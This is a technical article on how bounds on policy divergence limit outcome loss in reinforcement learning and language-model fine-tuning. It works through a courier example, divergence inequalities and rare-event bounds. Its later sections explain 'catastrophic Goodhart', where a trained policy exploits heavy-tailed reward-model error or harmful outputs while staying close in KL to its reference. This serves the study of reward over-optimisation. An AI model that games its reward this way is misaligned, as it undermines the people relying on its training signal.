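# When limits on policy divergence limit the loss in outcomes

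## Policies, returns and distances between policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback how to choose actions. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers often have an older policy with acceptable results and train a copy of it, which moves away from the original as training continues. The original is the reference policy. It might be a robot controller already in service, or a language model before its latest round of training.

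Measuring how far the new policy has drifted from the reference is fairly easy, because it requires only the two policies' action probabilities. But we may not know how much worse the new policy's results are until somebody runs it. The practical question is therefore how much worse the results can be if the reference performs acceptably and the new policy differs from it by a measured amount. Answering it requires exact definitions of "results" and "amount", and there are quite a few ways to define "amount".

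### Decisions and returns

Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) both build on this model. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the first state, and transition probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Each step also has a numerical reward.

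For a courier delivering parcels in a city, the state is the van's position and the parcels still on board, and an action is a choice of road at a junction. Traffic and lights determine the transition probabilities, and the reward is the fee for each parcel on delivery. At one junction, the courier's policy is to take the main road nine times in ten and a shortcut otherwise. Achiam and colleagues also assign costs to each step, such as parking fines, which the designer wants to keep below a limit while increasing reward.

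A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, which here is one shift. The return is the total reward in a trajectory, here the shift's takings. The horizon is the number of decisions, perhaps a hundred junctions. Many papers use a discount factor g between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed horizon, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by g^t. If the van has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each junction, g is 0.99. The weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g), which is called the effective horizon and is 100 in this example.

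The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Suppose that the main road from our junction leads to $60 of further takings on average and the shortcut to $50, if the courier drives as usual afterwards. With the 90/10 habit, the value is $59. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state, so the main road has an advantage of +$1 and the shortcut −$9. A courier who switches to 80/20 at this junction alone expects $58. The outcome loss is this $1 fall in expected return or, when outcomes are measured as costs, the rise in expected cost. The performance difference lemma extends the calculation to a change at every junction by adding up such advantages over the states that the new policy visits. We can only do this calculation if we know the two dollar figures, and a limit on divergence is useful mainly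 when we don't.

Together with the transition probabilities, a policy determines two distributions. The trajectory distribution gives the probability of each run, such as a shift from depot back to depot. The state-visitation distribution gives how often, on average, a run is in each state, such as the share of the day's decisions made at each junction. Changing the probabilities at one junction affects which junctions come next, so a new policy usually has a different visitation distribution. With discounting, Schulman and colleagues use visitation weights that sum to 1/(1 − g), whereas Achiam and colleagues multiply the weights by 1 − g so that they sum to 1. Anyone comparing constants between the two papers has to account for that factor.

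### Distances at a single decision

Let q be the reference policy's action probabilities at one state, and p the new policy's. In the example, q gives the main road 90% and the shortcut 10%, while p gives them 80% and 20%. The table lists the usual measures of how much p differs from q, and then of how much q differs from p.

| Measure | Definition | New from reference | Reference from new |
|---|---|---|---|
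| Total variation (TV) | half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | ½ Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| KL divergence | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.0444 | 0.0367 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | ln Σ p²/q | 0.105 | 0.0606 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.111 | 0.0625 |
| Maximum density ratio | largest p/q | 2 | 1.125 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so no event at this junction becomes more than ten percentage points more or less likely. The maximum density ratio measures proportional change, and here it is 2 because the shortcut has become twice as likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

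Rényi divergence is a whole family with a parameter a, the order. For a other than 1 the formula is ln(Σ p^a q^(1−a)) / (a − 1). van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that it never falls as the order rises. Order 1, as a limit, is KL. Order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared), and infinite order is the logarithm of the maximum density ratio, here ln 2 or 0.693. Order ½ depends only on the Hellinger distance and comes to 0.0202 in the example. (Their paper leaves out the factor of one half in both total variation and squared Hellinger distance, which doubles those two entries.)

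Most of these measures apply a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the density ratio p/q and average the result under q (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). The choice x ln x gives KL, x² − 1 gives chi-squared, and half the absolute value of x − 1 gives total variation. The measures differ in how fast they grow when an outcome becomes many times likelier than before. Total variation grows in proportion to the ratio and chi-squared with its square, while KL grows only a logarithmic factor faster than total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects KL and total variation, the two measures that appear most often, by bounding total variation by the square root of half the KL.

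### The two directions of KL

Swapping the policies changed the KL in the example from 0.0444 to 0.0367, which hardly matters. For an 89/11 policy against the same reference, the two directions give 0.00054 and 0.00052, and they keep getting closer as the policies do. They differ greatly when one policy does something that the other never does.

Suppose the new courier gives up the shortcut. KL from new to reference is −ln 0.9, about 0.105, while KL from reference to new is infinite. Suppose instead that the new courier keeps the old habits but, one time in a hundred, drives the wrong way down a one-way street, which the reference never does. KL from new to reference is now infinite, and KL from reference to new is about 0.01. KL from new to reference is therefore clearly the more useful measure when the concern is actions the reference never takes.

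Language-model fine-tuning usually uses this direction too. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of one). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of training the model for reward while penalising KL from the new model to the reference. This direction is used partly for convenience. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that it needs samples from the policy being trained, which online training already produces, whereas an unbiased gradient for the other direction needs samples from the reference.

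Trust-region methods improve a policy in many small steps and keep each new policy near the previous one. Schulman and colleagues measure the step by KL from the old policy to the new one, since their data come from the old policy, while Achiam and colleagues measure it from new to old. Some training runs use both directions. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) formulate reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty on KL from the new model to the initial one and a limit on KL from the current model to the new one. The two terms use different reference points, and keeping each step small only weakly limits the distance from the initial model after a thousand steps.

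Researchers use the labels "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently, so it is safer to name the two policies in order. Shah and colleagues call KL from new to reference the reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for the opposite order, and He and colleagues call the new-to-reference terms in their objective forward KL.

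### From one state to a whole run

Everything so far concerned one junction. Over a whole shift, "the divergence" could refer to at least four quantities: the divergence at a given state, its average over the states a run visits, its value at the worst state, and the divergence between the two trajectory distributions.

For KL, the average and the trajectory figure are nearly the same thing, thanks to the chain rule:

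KL between whole runs = expected sum, over the steps of a run, of the KL at the state reached in that step.

The KL between two policies' distributions over runs equals the expected sum of their KLs at the states visited, where the expectation is over runs of the policy that comes first in the KL. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) prove this for any finite-horizon process in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. The probability of a run is the product of a starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Both policies act in the same environment, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two products. The logarithm of what remains is a sum of log ratios, one per action, and averaging each of them at its own state gives the KL at that state. In a dialogue, the case Lang and colleagues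 had in mind, the user's replies are the transitions, so they cancel too. Tang and Munos give the version for a single text, where the KL of a sequence is the expected sum of the KLs of its tokens.

If the courier faces a hundred junctions and goes from 90/10 to 80/20 at each, the trajectory KL from new to reference adds up to 4.44 nats. Total variation doesn't add up this way because it can't exceed 1, but it rises from 0.1 at a single junction to about 0.85 over the whole shift. An observer who counted shortcuts over one shift could usually tell which policy the courier was following.

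A limit on the worst-state KL, the largest KL in any single context, also limits the trajectory KL. If no token's KL exceeds 0.0001, a response of 4,096 tokens has a KL of at most 0.41. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the converse fails: a limit on the trajectory KL does not limit the worst-state KL. In their example, two policies agree everywhere except in one context, which comes up with probability p and where the KL is 1. The trajectory KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the worst-state KL stays at 1. For instance, if a courier drives exactly like the reference except at one junction, reached once in ten thousand shifts, and the KL there is 1, the trajectory KL is 0.0001.

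The original guarantee of Schulman and colleagues depends on the divergence between the old and new policies at the state where it is largest. Limiting this divergence requires one constraint per state, which is impractical, so their algorithm limits the average divergence over the old policy's states instead. They used the average as a heuristic and reported similar performance in experiments. Achiam and colleagues later proved a bound that uses the average directly.

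### Limits and penalties

A policy can be kept close to a reference policy by maximising expected reward under a limit, with KL at most d, or by maximising expected reward minus a penalty of b times KL, where b is the reward deducted per nat. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the penalty as a constraint moved into the objective, and for a fixed reward the two methods produce the same policies as d and b vary. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the optimum under a penalty as the reference policy with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(reward/b), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL of this optimum never falls as b decreases, so each value of b corresponds to some value of d.

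Which ceiling, though, depends on the reward. Multiply all rewards by ten, leave b alone, and the optimum moves as far as if b had dropped to a tenth. A penalty therefore fixes no particular divergence in advance. It does give a bound after the fact, and the argument takes two lines. The reference itself is one of the candidates, with a KL of zero, so the optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective:

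(expected reward of the optimum) − b × KL ≥ (expected reward of the reference).

Rearranging shows that the KL from the optimum to the reference is at most the gain in expected reward divided by b. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves in its lemmas that the gain equals b times the sum of the KLs in both directions. At the optimum, the log of the ratio between each outcome's probability under the optimum and under the reference is (reward − c)/b for some constant c. Averaging this log ratio under the optimum gives the KL from the optimum to the reference, and averaging it under the reference gives minus the KL in the other direction. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels c and shows that the sum of the two KLs is the gain divided by b.

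The courier example fits this result. Suppose a dispatch app scores the shortcut one point above the main road, for speed, and sets b at 1.233. The best policy under the penalty is then 80/20. The gain is 0.1 points, and 0.1/1.233 is 0.0811, which is the sum of the two divergences, 0.0444 and 0.0367. The courier's earnings at this junction fell by a dollar even though the app's score rose, because the score measures speed. The inequality bounds divergence by the gain in whatever reward the training used, so any conclusion about other outcomes has to be drawn from the divergence.

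When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gain cannot exceed 1, so KL is at most 1/b, which is 20 nats per response for b = 0.05 and 1 nat for b = 1. This bound holds for any trained policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, even if it is not the exact optimum.

Even that can fail if the code does not apply the penalty that its formula describes. Tang and Munos show that one common shortcut, differentiating the simplest sample estimate of the KL, yields a gradient that averages to zero. Differentiating another popular estimate in the same way lowers the KL in the opposite direction and leads to a different optimum. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on mathematics problems with the first mistake, at values of b from 0.05 to 1, and some of the runs became unstable. The value of b in a training recipe is therefore weaker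 evidence that the policies are close than a direct measurement of the KL. Some recipes now omit the KL term, and the inequality gives no bound for them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works from 2025 that report better performance without it.

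## How a divergence limit caps the loss in a single decision

If the outcomes of a decision have a known worst and best value, the measured divergence between a new policy and its reference at that decision limits the loss in outcomes. The decision can be a courier's choice of road or a language model's whole response to a prompt. In the second case, each possible text is an action, and the limit applies only if the divergence was measured over whole responses.

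### Pairing up the shared probability

The range, R, is the difference between the best and worst values. At the courier's junction, where the two roads average $60 and $50, R is $10. Averages are enough here because the traffic after the turn is the same under both policies.

The probability that two policies share is the sum, over all actions, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give each action. It always equals 1 − TV. The reference policy takes the main road with probability 90% and the shortcut with probability 10%, while the courier's probabilities are 80% and 20%. They share 80% on the main road and 10% on the shortcut, for a total of 90%.

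Now let a single random draw drive both policies. With probability 1 − TV, it picks an action from the shared part and both policies take that action. Otherwise the new policy takes one of the actions it has become fonder of, in proportion to the increase, and the reference takes one of those that the new policy has cut back. Each policy still takes every action with its proper probability. The two can only get different outcomes when their actions differ, which happens with probability TV, and then the outcomes differ by at most R. Hence

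|expected outcome under the new policy − expected outcome under the reference| ≤ R × TV.

This construction is called the maximal coupling, and *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) builds it in the same way from the common part of two distributions. Its probability of disagreement equals TV, the smallest that any pairing can achieve (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*).

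In the courier example, the loss equals the bound. The two couriers choose different roads one time in ten, and each time the new one takes the $50 road while the old one takes the $60 road. The loss is 0.1 × $10 = $1, the same as we got from the advantages. In general, the bound is exact when all the probability that moves goes from a best action to a worst one. If there were a third road worth $58 and the ten percentage points went there instead, TV would still be 0.1 but the loss would be only 20 cents. Someone who knows the TV and the range, but not which actions are good, has to allow for a loss of the full dollar.

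The inequality limits gains as tightly as losses. If it caps the loss at a tenth of the range, it caps the gain at a tenth too, so a divergence limit strict enough to rule out serious harm in this way also rules out serious improvement.

Papers state the constant differently. Gibbs and Su use functions between −1 and 1, whose range is 2. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the largest absolute reward, M, which gives a bound of 2M × TV. For a reward between 0 and 1, this bound is twice as large as necessary unless one first subtracts ½ from every reward.

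### From KL to total variation

Engineers usually measure KL, and Pinsker's inequality converts it:

TV ≤ √(KL/2), and therefore outcome loss ≤ R × √(KL/2).

If the KL is 0.02 nats, TV is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so the loss is at most a tenth of the range. Some policies come very close to this bound on TV. If the reference splits 50/50 between two actions and the new policy splits 60/40, the KL is 0.0201 nats and TV is exactly 0.1.

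Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. It starts with a yes/no event that has probability p under the new policy and q under the reference. The KL between these two-outcome distributions is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) as x runs from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². The step from one event to whole policies uses the data-processing inequality: sorting outcomes into coarser groups can lower a KL but never raise it. So the KL between the policies is at least kl(p, q) for every event, including the event on which they differ most. There the difference is TV, which gives KL ≥ 2 TV².

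The proof also shows where the square root comes from. Each small move of x away from q adds to the KL in proportion to the remaining distance, so the total is the area of a triangle and grows with the square of the shift. A small KL is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A KL of 0.02 permits a loss of 10% of the range, and reducing that to 1% requires a KL a hundred times smaller, 0.0002.

Pinsker's bound is loosest when the probabilities are far from one half, because x(1 − x) is then well below ¼. With the 90/10 reference, a KL of 0.02 from new to reference lets the shortcut's probability rise to about 16.5%, a loss of 65 cents compared with Pinsker's limit of a dollar. The 80/20 courier has a TV of 0.1, while its KL of 0.0444 gives a limit of 0.149. Because TV is symmetric, we can also use the KL in the other direction, 0.0367, which gives a tighter limit of 0.135.

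Pinsker's limit on TV reaches 1 when the KL is 2 nats. From there on the bound is vacuous, because it permits a loss of the whole range. A penalty of b = 1 on a 0-or-1 training reward limits the KL to 1 nat, so any other outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether a reader finds the response polite, can fall by at most 0.71 on average. With b = 0.05 the KL limit is 20 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on the loss.

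The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works for large KL:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

One of Canonne's proofs also uses the shared probability. If p and q now stand for the two policies' probabilities for each action, then summing the smaller of p and q over all actions gives 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least (Σ√(pq))². By Jensen's inequality, that square is at least e^(−KL). So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the bound.

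Neither inequality is the best possible at every KL. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, looks for the tightest limit on TV that depends only on the KL, which can be found by searching only pairs of two-outcome distributions. The last column of the table gives this limit.

| KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Largest TV possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
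| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 3 | vacuous | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| 5 | vacuous | 0.997 | 0.993 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter upper limit on total variation distance when the KL divergence is below 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter above that. For small KL divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is larger than Pinsker's by a factor of about √2.

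Canonne points out that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never vacuous, and uses it to work out how many tosses it takes to tell a biased coin from a fair one with very high confidence. Keeping the limit on TV below 1 matters for that calculation, but much less for a guarantee about losses. At 5 nats, the bound guarantees only that the new policy loses no more than 99.7% of the range, and at 20 nats it protects only about a billionth of the range. A tighter inequality could improve this only slightly, because some pairs of policies 5 nats apart have a TV of 0.993, as the last column shows.

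### The whole distribution of outcomes

An average can hide a lot, and we often want to know how bad the bad days are. Total variation limits the change in probability of every event, and "the outcome is at most x" is an event. So the cumulative distributions of outcomes, F_new(x) and F_ref(x), satisfy

|F_new(x) − F_ref(x)| ≤ TV for every x.

The largest gap between two cumulative distributions is called the Kolmogorov metric, one of the ten distances that Gibbs and Su compare. The inequality doesn't include the worst or best possible value, so unlike the bound on the average, it also holds for unbounded outcomes.

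TV limits how far a quantile can fall in rank. If the new policy's outcome is at most x with probability u, then the reference's outcome is at most x with probability at least u − TV. The new policy's u-quantile is therefore no lower than the reference's (u − TV)-quantile. For example, if the reference courier earns at least $56 after the junction on six days in ten, a new courier with a TV of 0.1 earns at least $56 on five or more days in ten.

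This guarantee limits the loss in percentiles, not dollars. A drop of ten percentiles may cost pennies if the reference's takings are close together, or most of a day's pay if good and bad days differ widely. When TV is 0.1, there is no guarantee for the worst tenth of days, because u − TV is then zero or negative and the reference has no quantile to compare with. A new courier could therefore crash the van one day in ten and still be within that limit.

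Our inequality gives F_new ≤ F_ref + TV, which is first-order stochastic dominance up to a slack of TV. Full dominance, which the inequality does not guarantee, would mean that the new policy is at least as good as the reference policy at every quantile. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) defines it by the condition that one cumulative distribution is nowhere above the other.

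The slack can be read as a share of outcomes to trim. *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order* (2014) shows that the share we have to trim from each of two distributions before the first dominates the second is the largest amount by which the first cumulative distribution exceeds the second. With a TV of 0.1, discarding the new policy's worst tenth of outcomes and the reference's best tenth is enough for the new policy's remaining outcomes to dominate the reference's.

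The pair of distributions in that paper gives a numerical example. Under the reference, the outcome is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and under the new policy it is the square of such a number. The cumulative distributions are x and √x. The gap between them is largest at x = ¼, where it is ½ − ¼ = ¼, so the order reverses after we trim a quarter of the probability from each distribution. TV is also ¼. The average outcome falls from ½ to ⅓, a loss of about 0.167, which is within the limit of 0.25.

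No limit on TV above zero can guarantee dominance itself, because TV measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, not whether the move was for the better. If the reference doesn't always produce the worst outcome, we can move an arbitrarily small amount of probability from a better outcome to the worst one. The new policy is then within the limit, but the reference dominates it.

Best-of-n sampling shows that two policies equally far from the reference can be better or worse than it, depending on how responses are selected. The model draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves that the resulting policy dominates the reference at every quantile of that reward, and that its KL from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4, the KL is at most 0.636 nats and the TV is at most 0.472. If the model keeps the lowest-scoring of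 the four responses instead, the new policy is exactly as far from the reference in both KL and TV when there are no ties, but the reference dominates it. If the reference's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 for the reference, 0.8 for best-of-four and 0.2 for worst-of-four.

### Rare disasters

Some outcomes are so bad that we care about little except their probability. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from the new policy to the reference is at most 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 71% on the disaster's probability under the new policy, which is valid but much too pessimistic.

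We get the exact limit by skipping Pinsker and applying the data-processing inequality to the event itself. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use the same reduction to two outcomes. The KL between "disaster" and "no disaster" under the two policies can't exceed the KL between the policies, so the disaster's new probability p must satisfy

p ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.999999) ≤ 1.

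The largest solution is p = 0.0951, or about 9.5%. To check, ln(0.0951/0.000001) = ln 95,100 = 11.463, so the first term is 0.0951 × 11.463 = 1.090. The second term is 0.9049 × ln 0.9049 = −0.090, and the sum is 1.000.

A policy reaches this figure if it causes the disaster 9.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as the reference does when no disaster occurs. The disaster is then 95,000 times more likely than under the reference, but KL includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 11.5, weighted by the 9.5% probability of disaster.

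Tightening the limit to 0.02 nats lowers the maximum probability of disaster to 0.29%, still nearly 3,000 times the probability under the reference. At 5 nats the maximum is 41%. From 13.8 nats upward, which is −ln(0.000001), the limit allows a policy that makes the disaster certain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the general condition that the limit is informative only if the KL is smaller than minus the logarithm of the event's probability under the reference. Setting b = 0.05 permits 20 nats, so that limit is uninformative here.

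Making the reference safer lowers the limit surprisingly little. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give an upper limit, p ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/q), that depends on the reference's probability q only through its logarithm. At 1 nat, it gives 12.3% in our example, a little above the exact limit of 9.5%. If the disaster were a thousand times rarer under the reference, at one in a billion, the exact limit would fall only to 5.9%.

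Other measures of divergence treat the same event very differently:

| Limit on divergence | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|
| TV at most 0.707 (Pinsker's limit at 1 nat) | 71% |
| KL from reference to new at most 1 nat | 63% |
| KL from new to reference at most 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most 1 nat | 0.13% |
| Density ratio at most e, or 2.72 | 0.00027% |

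A limit on TV permits the same absolute increase in probability for every event, however rare. If a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance under the old policy, a TV of 0.01 lets that chance rise to about 1%, ten thousand times higher. A cap of 2.72 on the density ratio keeps it to at most 2.72 in a million. The same cap limits the expected value of any loss that can't be negative to 2.72 times its old value. It also keeps the KL within 1 nat, because an average log ratio can't exceed the largest one. But a KL limit of 1 nat doesn't cap the ratio at 2.72, and here it lets the disaster's probability reach about 35,000 times what the ratio cap allows.

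The cap also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recommends KL from reference to new for training models on mathematics and database queries, because it penalises a model for dropping solutions that the reference would have found, and reports that this reduces forgetting. But this direction penalises new behaviour that the reference avoids only weakly. A limit of 1 nat allows the new policy to choose the disaster with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, even if the reference never does.

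Rényi divergences of order above 1 lie between KL and the density-ratio cap. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends neighbourhoods built from them when the uncertainty is about the tails of a distribution. At order 2, the cap on a disaster's probability scales roughly with the square root of its probability under the reference, so a disaster a hundred times rarer under the reference has a cap about ten times lower.

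The two-outcome calculation is also useful for ordinary failures. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that it holds for the average of any outcome between 0 and 1, with the two averages in place of p and q. Suppose the reference policy succeeds at a task 99% of the time and the KL from new to reference is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the new policy succeeds at least 89% of the time, and solving the two-outcome equation raises that guarantee to 96.4%.

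A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.0000004 nats to keep the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster below two in a million. A KL that small can't be confirmed from an ordinary number of samples.

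## How a small divergence can hide an unlimited loss

The proof of the R × TV bound uses the finite range R to cap the difference in outcomes when the two policies disagree. Without that cap, two policies that almost never disagree can have very different average outcomes, because a rare disagreement can cause a loss of any size.

A limit on KL restricts the loss more than a limit on TV does, because KL adds an extra penalty for making a very rare outcome common. Whether that penalty is large enough to limit the loss depends on how quickly the reference policy's probabilities fall as the loss grows.

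### A courier with unlimited liability

Suppose a courier's accidents and repairs cost at least $1 a shift, and under the reference policy the cost exceeds t dollars with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1. A cost above $10 occurs on average once in a hundred shifts, and a cost above $1 million once in a trillion. The expected cost is the area under the probability curve, 1 + ∫₁^∞ t⁻² dt = $2.

A new policy raises the probability of exceeding $1 million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. It keeps the relative probabilities of all costs below $1 million, and of all costs above it, as they were. The density ratio is then constant on each side of the threshold, so the two-outcome formula gives the whole KL from new to reference:

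0.0001 × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹²) + 0.9999 × ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.00184 − 0.00010 = 0.00174 nats.

If the cost had a finite range, Pinsker's inequality would limit the increase in expected cost from such a KL to 3% of that range. But costs above $1 million average $2 million under this reference, so the expected cost rises by about 0.0001 × $2 million = $200, to roughly a hundred times its old level. A trial of 1,000 shifts would probably miss the change, because the new courier has a 90% chance of completing it without a million-dollar accident. The percentile guarantee still holds, with a TV of only 0.0001, but it doesn't reflect the extra $200.

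Moving the threshold further out makes the KL smaller without reducing the added cost:

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rise in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 thousand | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 0.13 | $200 |
| $1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 | $200 |
| $1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000024 | $200 |
| $1 trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000000031 | $200 |

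Each row sets the new probability to 100/t, so the KL is about (100/t) × (ln(100t) − 1), which goes to zero as t grows. If the new probability falls a little more slowly, as t^(−0.8), the added cost grows while the KL shrinks. At t = 10¹⁰, the KL is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the added cost is $200. At t = 10²⁰, the KL is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the added cost is about $20,000.

The expected cost can even be infinite. Suppose the courier follows the reference on 999 shifts in 1,000 and on the other one adopts a habit whose cost exceeds t with probability 1/t, which has an infinite mean. The habit's KL from the reference is 1 − ln 2, or 0.307 nats. KL is convex, so the mixture's KL is at most a thousandth of that, 0.0003 nats. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) analyses this problem for financial losses, where the worry is that the loss model is wrong. It finds that if the reference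 model is heavy-tailed, every KL limit above zero admits alternatives with infinite expected loss, and it credits three papers from 2014 and 2015 with hinting at this earlier.

The example has infinite variance, but the loss can also be unlimited when the variance is finite. Kruse and colleagues include lognormal reference models, for which the variance and all higher moments are finite. If the logarithm of the courier's cost has a standard normal distribution, raising the probability of a cost above $1 million to 10⁻⁴ requires a divergence of about 0.009 nats and adds more than $100 to the expected cost.

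### The theorems

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that its probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(ax), goes to infinity for every a > 0. For any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with a mean above M and a KL of less than ε from the reference. If the reference is light-tailed, a limit on KL limits the mean, and the difference in means goes to zero as the KL does.

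The proof of the first theorem generalises the table. Suppose we raise the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of t. This moves a probability of about c/t to values above t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c. If q is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the KL is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). A heavy tail means that, for any a > 0, q is larger than e^(−a × t) once t is large enough, so ln(1/q) is smaller than a × t and the KL is smaller than a × c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero as t grows, while the mean still rises by at least about c, and c can be as large as we like.

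With an exponential tail, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the KL approaches a positive limit instead of zero. If the courier's cost had an exponential distribution with the same mean of $2, raising the probability of a cost above $1 million to 10⁻⁴ would take about 50 nats, compared with 0.0017 before.

For the second theorem, Kwa and colleagues find the distribution that reaches a given mean with the least KL divergence. It has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the outcome in place of the reward. In the exponential example, this distribution gives the highest possible expected cost at 0.00174 nats, which is $2.12. Both references have an expected cost of $2, but the same divergence limit allows a rise of 12 cents under the exponential reference and an unlimited rise under the other.

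### From distributions to language models

These two theorems are about distributions of a single number, but a language model outputs tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the heavy-tailed result to any process in which each action leads to exactly one next state and the return depends only on the final state. Text generation is such a process, because each token determines the next state and the reward model scores the finished text.

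The proof starts from the reference policy's distribution over complete texts. It multiplies the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another, chosen so that the texts scoring above t have a total probability of c/t. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the KL between the two distributions over texts equals the KL between the two distributions over scores. The first theorem shows that this KL can be made as small as we like. A policy produces the new distribution if it gives each next token its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

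The condition on transitions is important for other applications. A courier, for example, cannot control how often other drivers run red lights. If the heavy tail comes entirely from such events, and they are equally likely whatever the courier does, no change of policy can make them more common. The danger arises when the reference policy occasionally takes actions with enormous expected losses, because a new policy can take those actions more often.

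The theorem also proves only that such policies exist within the limit. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. But a guarantee still has to cover every policy within the limit.

### From inflated rewards to inflated costs

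Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with a reward model that overstates quality. They write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward while their KL from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. By the second theorem, their true quality returns to the reference's level, so the user gains nothing from the training but has no outcome loss either. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

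To show a loss in outcomes, we apply the first theorem to the real cost instead of the measured reward. If the real cost has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, there are policies arbitrarily close to the reference with arbitrarily high expected cost. This holds even if the reward model has no error. Evidence about one tail therefore can't replace evidence about the other, since the measured reward may have a light upper tail even when the harm from a model's worst outputs has a heavy one.

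Training also affects the two tails differently. It optimizes for high rewards, so it will exploit a heavy tail in the reward if it can find one. It shifts the policy towards large real losses only when the outputs that cause them also score well, or when the reward ignores the losses and the policy drifts.

### What reward-model scores look like

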